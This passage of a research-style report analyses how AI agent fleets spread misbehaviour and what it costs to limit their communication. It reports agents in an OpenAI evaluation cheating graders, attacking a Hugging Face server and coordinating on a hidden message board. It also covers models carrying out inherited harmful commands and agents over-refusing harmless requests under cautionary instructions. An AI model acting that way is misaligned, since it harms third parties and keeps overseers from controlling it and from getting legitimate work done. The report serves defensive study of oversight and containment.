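Unsolved tasks caused much of the activity. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a task.

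The agents rarely gave up on the impossible tasks, and many began searching their surroundings for a way to cheat. Removing those tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report them, would probably have kept many agents from looking for a message board. Cutting communication would have left the tasks in place, so the agents would still have had a reason to search.

Standing instructions may also have made a large difference. The evaluation used only light, generic ones. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran agents with the software and instructions it uses in Codex, its coding product, and found that their tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level.

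The 93 percent figure does not rule out spread, however, because it shows only which agents came to the board, not whether the board changed what they did next. A place to ask for help mainly attracts stuck agents, even if they then copy most of their behavior from one another.

The timing of the attack is strong evidence of such copying. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated this and posted the method. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Many of these agents had been stuck on impossible tasks since long before, but most joined only after the method appeared.

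Most of the agents that joined were already looking for a way past the grader and found one to try on the board. They did not join simply because others told them to. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Each agent could have several motives: 97 wanted access to the grading system or information about it, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

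Agents also adopted limits from one another, though rarely. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked for permission on the board. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the plan. Far more often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how many agents with impossible tasks never found the board but tried to attack Hugging Face by themselves. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much of the attack a successful cut would have prevented, but it was probably a large part, because hundreds of agents relied on a method and credentials that a few had found and shared.

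### Unplanned channels in other test setups

The September 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, found channels similar to OpenAI's package service in public software for testing agents. To audit 14 setups, the researchers examined 15 code repositories and 70 source and documentation files, and ran five tests of specific paths.

In the container test described earlier, two environments in mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, shared a network. Information passed between them over that network until the researchers removed the receiver's network. Harbor, another program for running tests, gives each project its own network. When the researchers tried the same kind of transfer there, the sender could read its own marker but the receiver couldn't. Both programs use separate containers, so an operator can't assume that separate containers are isolated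 from each other.

Some setups had stronger boundaries. Inspect, a testing framework, generates configurations with networking switched off. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads a fresh copy of its retail data for each attempt, and two copies remained independent when the researchers checked. Even so, an operator can't tell from a benchmark's name how well it isolates agents, because different users run the same benchmark on different infrastructure.

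In the container test, the researchers gave the receiver the sender's address, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would find the path by itself, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

An open channel also matters more if agents act on what arrives through it. Wu and colleagues tested whether they do with RogueHandoff-20, their set of 20 scenarios of harmful requests and inherited work. The table shows how often each of the four models carried out the harmful step.

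| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The extra effect of inherited work is clearest for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful with DeepSeek and seven with GLM-5.3, and none changed the other way with either model. Qwen obeyed most of the direct requests, which left little room for an increase, and its results differed in only three scenarios.

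In a smaller experiment, agents received only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the harmful work. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 runs, all among the 22 in which the material ended with a complete command that the agent only had to carry out. In the other 38 runs, the material ended partway through text or reasoning. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 runs, but it stalled or ran out of time instead of completing the task safely.

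These results suggest that a ready-made command may be more dangerous to pass on than a longer but unfinished plan. A gateway could remove pending commands when one agent hands work to another, so the new agent has to make a fresh decision about each action. Wu and colleagues recommend checking authorization again at the handoff, but they did not test whether either measure reduces harm.

### How to list the channels a fleet really has

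A diagram of planned connections would not have revealed OpenAI's message board, because the package service appeared there only as a way to install software. An operator has to test what agents can actually pass to one another. Wu and colleagues recommend doing this with fresh markers, random pieces of text that exist nowhere else. A full check could proceed as follows:

1. List every place where one agent could leave something that another might read. These include networks, folders, caches, proxies, shared accounts, records in shared applications and public websites that accept edits.
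2. Confirm that the receiving environment can't already read the marker. Then write the marker from the sending environment and read it back there. If the sender can't read its own marker, the test has failed and says nothing about the path.
3. Try to read the marker from the receiving environment while both are running.
4. Try again from an environment that starts after the first has ended and the normal cleanup has run. This finds stored material that connects agents working at different times.
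5. Close each path that no task needs, then repeat the test. Treat every remaining path as a planned channel, with the same limits and logs as the others.

Suppose a fleet has four types of environment and 10 shared places. There are 16 combinations of sender and receiver, including pairs of the same type, so testing every combination in all 10 places takes 160 transfers. Testing later readers as well doubles this to 320. A script can run that many after every rebuild or change of settings. Such a test on July 6 could have shown that the rebuilt package service still carried messages, if the testers had tried the functions the agents later used.

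That condition is the main weakness of marker tests, because they cover only the places somebody thought to list. To find other places, an operator can put test agents in a closed copy of the system, give them impossible tasks, and record where they write and what they read. OpenAI is developing tests in which its models search for gaps in its research environment. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

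Logs from normal work can reveal further channels. The clearest sign is an agent reading something an unrelated agent wrote, especially in a place neither agent needs for its task. This works only if the logs record reads as well as writes and agents can't change them.

Even a careful search may miss minor channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorized messages that agents sent through the package service during the attack. The rest went through other functions of the same service, and some agents also exchanged files through outside websites. After a cut, one message on a minor channel is enough to direct other agents to a new board, as the notice on DSEwiki did. Pausing the agents and closing all known channels at once is therefore safer than closing them one by one while the agents are still working.

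## What legitimate work these controls disrupt

Every control on communication also delays or blocks messages that agents need for legitimate work. An agent may wait for an answer, repeat work that another agent has finished, or never learn that a test is broken. The size of the loss depends on the task. In one comparison of agent teams, a lack of communication lowered the success rate by about five percentage points on software repairs and by half on a planning task.

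### Measuring the losses in advance

Before switching on a control, operators can estimate these losses by replaying logged traffic through it. A program reads the gateway's log in order, applies the proposed limit to each message, and marks the message as delivered, delayed or refused, without affecting the live agents. The log needs to record who sent each message, who read it and when, and which task it belonged to.

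| Loss | What to count in the replay |
|---|---|
| Delay | Minutes that a late message would have held up an agent with nothing else to do |
| Work stopped outright | Tasks whose result relied on a message that the control would have refused |
| Lower accuracy | Extra wrong answers, on tasks with a known solution, once the blocked votes and corrections are gone |
| Duplicated effort | Cost of the work that agents skipped because of a message that the control would have blocked |
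| Lost safety warnings | Share of warnings that would no longer arrive before the recipient reads the harmful material |

The total delay to messages can be a misleading measure of disruption. Suppose a throttle would have held 200 of a day's messages for five minutes each, almost 17 hours in total. If the recipients had other work to do in 180 of those cases, only the other 20 messages would have kept agents waiting, for a total of 100 minutes. But if six of those 20 came one after another on the same task, that task would have finished half an hour late.

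Whether a warning arrives before the cheat matters more than how long it is delayed. In Vaid's experiments, a warning worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterward. A virus throttle can make the warning arrive second, because it lets a cheat from a regular partner through at once but holds a warning from an agent that has never written to the recipient before. It can also block a warning to the whole fleet, as it can stop a coordinator that briefs its helpers. If the logs contain few real warnings, the operator can add invented ones to the replay.

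A replay can't show how agents would react to the limit. They might resend a refused message, ask someone else or find another channel. A live trial that applies the limit to a random half of new tasks would show this, but an operator would need about 1,100 tasks in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80 to 75 percent.

### How many links an accurate team needs

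Removing links between agents slows the spread of a false claim, but it also leaves the agents less able to outvote a mistake. Niu and colleagues' second theorem shows when a network can be both accurate and safe from such spread, though only in a mathematical model, not among real agents.

In the model, each agent has its own answer, receives one from every neighbor and goes with the majority, breaking ties at random. The example has 32 agents, and each agent's own answer is right 65 percent of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right and what R would be at two levels of susceptibility, q, the chance that an exposed agent adopts a false claim. Each link carries an exposure of 0.12 while an agent stays affected, as in the earlier example.

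| Links per agent | Majority is right | R if q = 1/3 | R if q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 31 (all connected) | 96% | 1.24 | 2.48 |

To reach 90 percent accuracy, every agent needs at least 16 links. The theorem follows because R equals q × 0.12 × the network's connectedness, and a network's connectedness is at least its average number of links. With 16 or more links per agent, R is therefore at least q × 0.12 × 16, or 1.92 × q, which is below 1 only if q is below about 0.52. Above that level, no arrangement of links makes the team both 90 percent accurate and safe from spread. At q = 1/3, networks with 16 to 24 links per agent meet both conditions, and at q = 1/6 even a fully connected network is safe.

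The 0.52 is illustrative, because Niu and colleagues chose the accuracy and the exposure per link instead of measuring them. Small changes in these values have large effects. If each agent is right 75 percent of the time, six links are enough for 90 percent accuracy, and R is then only 0.72 even if every exposure leads to adoption. If each agent is right 60 percent of the time, connecting all 32 gives only about 87 percent accuracy, so the 90 percent target cannot be reached even without any spread.

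The model also assumes that all answers are equally good, that agents vote once without discussion and, most importantly, that their errors are independent. Copies of one model often make the same mistake. Suppose one task in five has a flaw that leads every agent to the same wrong answer, and each agent is right 81 percent of the time on the other tasks. Each agent is then right 65 percent of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, and with eight links it already reaches 79 percent. Cutting from 16 links to 8 therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point instead of seven, so a group of similar agents may lose less from sparse links than the theorem suggests.

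An operator can also avoid part of the conflict by having agents answer separately and using an ordinary program to count the votes. The team then gets second opinions without any agent reading another's work. This works for questions with short answers, but not for a design or a long program, where a second opinion is valuable for its comments.

### How teams perform without communication

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured what communication adds to real agents' work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task and gave every setup the same total number of steps. In the team without communication, agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. The table shows the average success rates.

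| Task | One agent | Team without communication | Team in which all can talk | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | – | 28% |

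The team without communication did worse than the team in which all agents could talk, by 16 percentage points in planning, 14 in web research, 10 in office tasks, 6 in financial analysis and 5 in software repairs. Kim and colleagues explain that isolated agents repeat one another's errors and have no chance to correct them. Part of the gap may also come from the final step, which joined the results without comparing them or taking a vote.

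On four of the six tasks, a single agent did better than the team without communication. If an operator has to cut the links within a team, giving the whole job to one agent may be better than letting the members continue in isolation. The main exception was financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, such as reading company filings and following the news. Planning was harder to divide because each step depended on the one before. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while teams spent their effort on messages about the task.

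Communication uses extra tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and a limit would reduce that use. The team without communication used 58 percent more tokens than a single agent, while the team in which all could talk used 263 percent more. Talking didn't prevent duplicated effort. On a scale where 1 means identical output, the agents' work overlapped by 0.50 when all could talk and by 0.41 with a coordinator.

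These teams had at most four agents, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each setup. The models are also more than a year old. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent solved about 45 percent of the tasks. Newer models pass that level on more tasks, so cutting communication may now disrupt short jobs like these less.

Removing only some links disrupts less legitimate work than removing all of them. Niu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which agents that debated with fewer links used fewer tokens and kept their accuracy. But Shen and colleagues found that sparse links also weaken corrections from an agent that has the right answer.

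### Large jobs that depend on shared results

Large teams can lose more from these controls, because their members decide together what to work on. In a test by Anthropic, 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that the team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens. Agents that worked in parallel without a forum found 21 using about 6.5 million.

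The team with the forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the isolated agents. But about half of its flaws were in parts of the software that the isolated agents had no instructions to search. Within the same parts, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum helped mainly by letting agents choose new places to look, build tools and specialize. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found flaws that the other missed. An operator that closes the forum during an outbreak could keep the search going by assigning each agent a separate part of the software, though the agents would no longer extend the search themselves.

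Mathematical proofs depend even more on communication. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check step by step. They used general tools and a shared database, under several layers of safety controls. The formalization took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

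A formal proof consists of many smaller results that build on one another, so an agent often can't finish its part until it can read another agent's. If the longest chain of dependent results has 60 results and a gateway holds each one for 10 minutes for review, the project takes 10 hours longer. If the gateway instead limits each result to one new reader a minute, a result that 500 agents need takes more than eight hours to reach the last of them. Dividing the agents into groups would cause less delay if each group worked on a separate branch of the proof and passed on only finished results.

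Formal proofs are also a good case for leaving a channel open, because a proof checker rejects any result whose steps don't follow, however many agents have copied it. Strict limits make more sense for work without such a check. But the checker covers only the proof itself, so agents could still use the same database to pass on other misbehavior, such as a way to get around the network's restrictions. Martin describes a successful project but doesn't compare results with and without the database, so it's unclear how much a limit would have hurt the work.

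Anthropic notes that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle to deal with one another as independent colleagues. Limits that cut open-ended discussion but keep well-defined requests, such as segmentation with fixed message forms, may therefore preserve much of a team's output.

### When nobody checks the whole system

Cutting communication could also make a team less safe if agents use it to point out problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more communication helps. One project manager and eight coding agents, all copies of the same Claude model, built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. No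 program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. In the basic team, the manager handed out tasks and the coders couldn't message one another. The table shows how much each change to this setup raised the share of cases caught, averaged over the models.

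| Change to the basic team | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (possibly due to chance) |
| Written safety requirements from the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder in charge of safety for the whole system | 26.4 |
| Written requirements and a safety lead | 31.8 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Group chat helped somewhat on this task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but neither group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably made teams safer across models and tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part, tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a problem they noticed. The same behavior appeared on a second task, recommending news articles, but explained the gap less clearly.

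Closing a general chat may therefore reduce safety only slightly, but taking away the safety lead's access could reduce it a lot. The lead needs to test the combined program and change any part of it, which strict segmentation would prevent. With that access, the lead could also spread misbehavior widely if it became affected, so it needs the same protection as a coordinator. The written requirements are easier to keep because they go only from the manager to the coders, and a gateway can deliver them once at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams had no spreading misbehavior to contain.

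### Warnings that leave the channel open

A warning reduces adoption rather than exposures, so it can lower R without delaying messages. The single warning in Vaid's team chat cut cheating by about as much as an operator would expect from blocking four out of five exposures.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a short warning telling agents that some others carry self-spreading ideas. It instructs agents to refuse any request that they are also asked to pass on, and to help stop the spread. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by having an AI model write more than 150 attack messages over 15 rounds, learning each time from how the previous ones had failed. None spread beyond the first recipient, and most didn't convince even that agent. In other tests, warned agents sometimes persuaded affected ones to delete the idea from their instruction files.

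The repeated attacks were all against one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The warning is also about ideas that come with an open request for agents to spread them. A cheat in a shared record comes with no such request, so agents might copy it without thinking of the warning. For reward hacking, a warning about the specific broken test or forbidden shortcut, like the warnings in Vaid's experiments, is probably a better choice.

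In their main tests, Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure how often warned agents refuse legitimate requests. This could happen often in some fleets, because managers also ask agents to do something and pass it on, such as "Use the new login server, and tell your helpers to do the same." An operator can test for this by sending warned and unwarned agents the same set of ordinary relay requests from the logs.

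An older experiment suggests that the loss can be large. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one of them an urgent message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode. The researchers compared a general instruction to watch for attacks with a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different attack. Each defense had a second version in which the agent also alerted its colleagues. They separately measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

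| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be careful | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be careful and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented about 11 more explosions in every 100 runs, but agents also refused many more harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted only 17 percent of harmless requests, down from 92 percent. The memories gave similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation. This may be because an example of a specific attack shows agents what to refuse, while a general call for caution makes them suspicious of anything unusual.

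Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent that refuses one may still do its normal job well. The models are also old, and the experiment used only one laboratory and one kind of attack. But the results show why an operator should measure refusals as well as successful attacks, since the instructions would look like a clear improvement if only successful attacks were counted.

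Suspicion can also silence agents that are right. 冷眸 reports that in Anthropic's experiments on groups whose members each held part of the information, making agents more suspicious suppressed correct objections, while leaving them open made manipulation more likely. No single level of trust solved both problems, and even the best groups were right only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Varying trust by source may work better, for example by marking messages from outside the fleet as unverified. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that believed they were talking on a social network were much harder to affect.

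### What each control slows and what it costs

The last column of the table shows where the evidence on cost comes from. "Calculation" means an estimate from assumed numbers, not a test.

| Control | What it slows | What it costs | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message budget | All sending by one agent | Late replies, fewer second opinions, and unfinished work once the budget runs out | Mathematical model; agent teams without communication |
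| Virus throttle | First contact with new recipients | Late or blocked briefings and fleet-wide warnings | Traffic from computers and instant messaging; calculation |
| Cap on total recipients | Spread to new recipients at any speed | Coordinators that run out of permitted contacts | Computer traffic; calculation |
| Segmentation | Spread between groups | Lost corrections, duplicated work and no overall safety check | Experiments with small agent teams |
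| Circuit breaker | Spread through one tool or record | No access to honest work and warnings stored there, and a backlog to review | Calculation |
| Quarantine | Spread from suspected agents | Lost work by healthy agents wrongly cut off, and lost help from honest ones | Experiments with agents; calculation |
| Pause of the whole fleet | All spread while it lasts | All work while it lasts | Calculation |
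| Warning in standing instructions | Adoption after exposure | Refusal of some harmless requests | Experiments with older models |
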